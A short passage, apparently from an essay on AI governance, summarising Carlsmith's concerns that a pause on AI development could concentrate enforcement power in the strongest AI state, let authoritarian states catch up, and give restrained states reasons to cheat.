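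Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. No neutral authority is strong enough to stop a great power, so enforcement may fall to whichever country or coalition has the strongest AI, whereas an aviation authority can ground aircraft without building any. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states that used a pause to catch up. A coalition that kept its lead to prevent this would give the states it restrained a reason to cheat.
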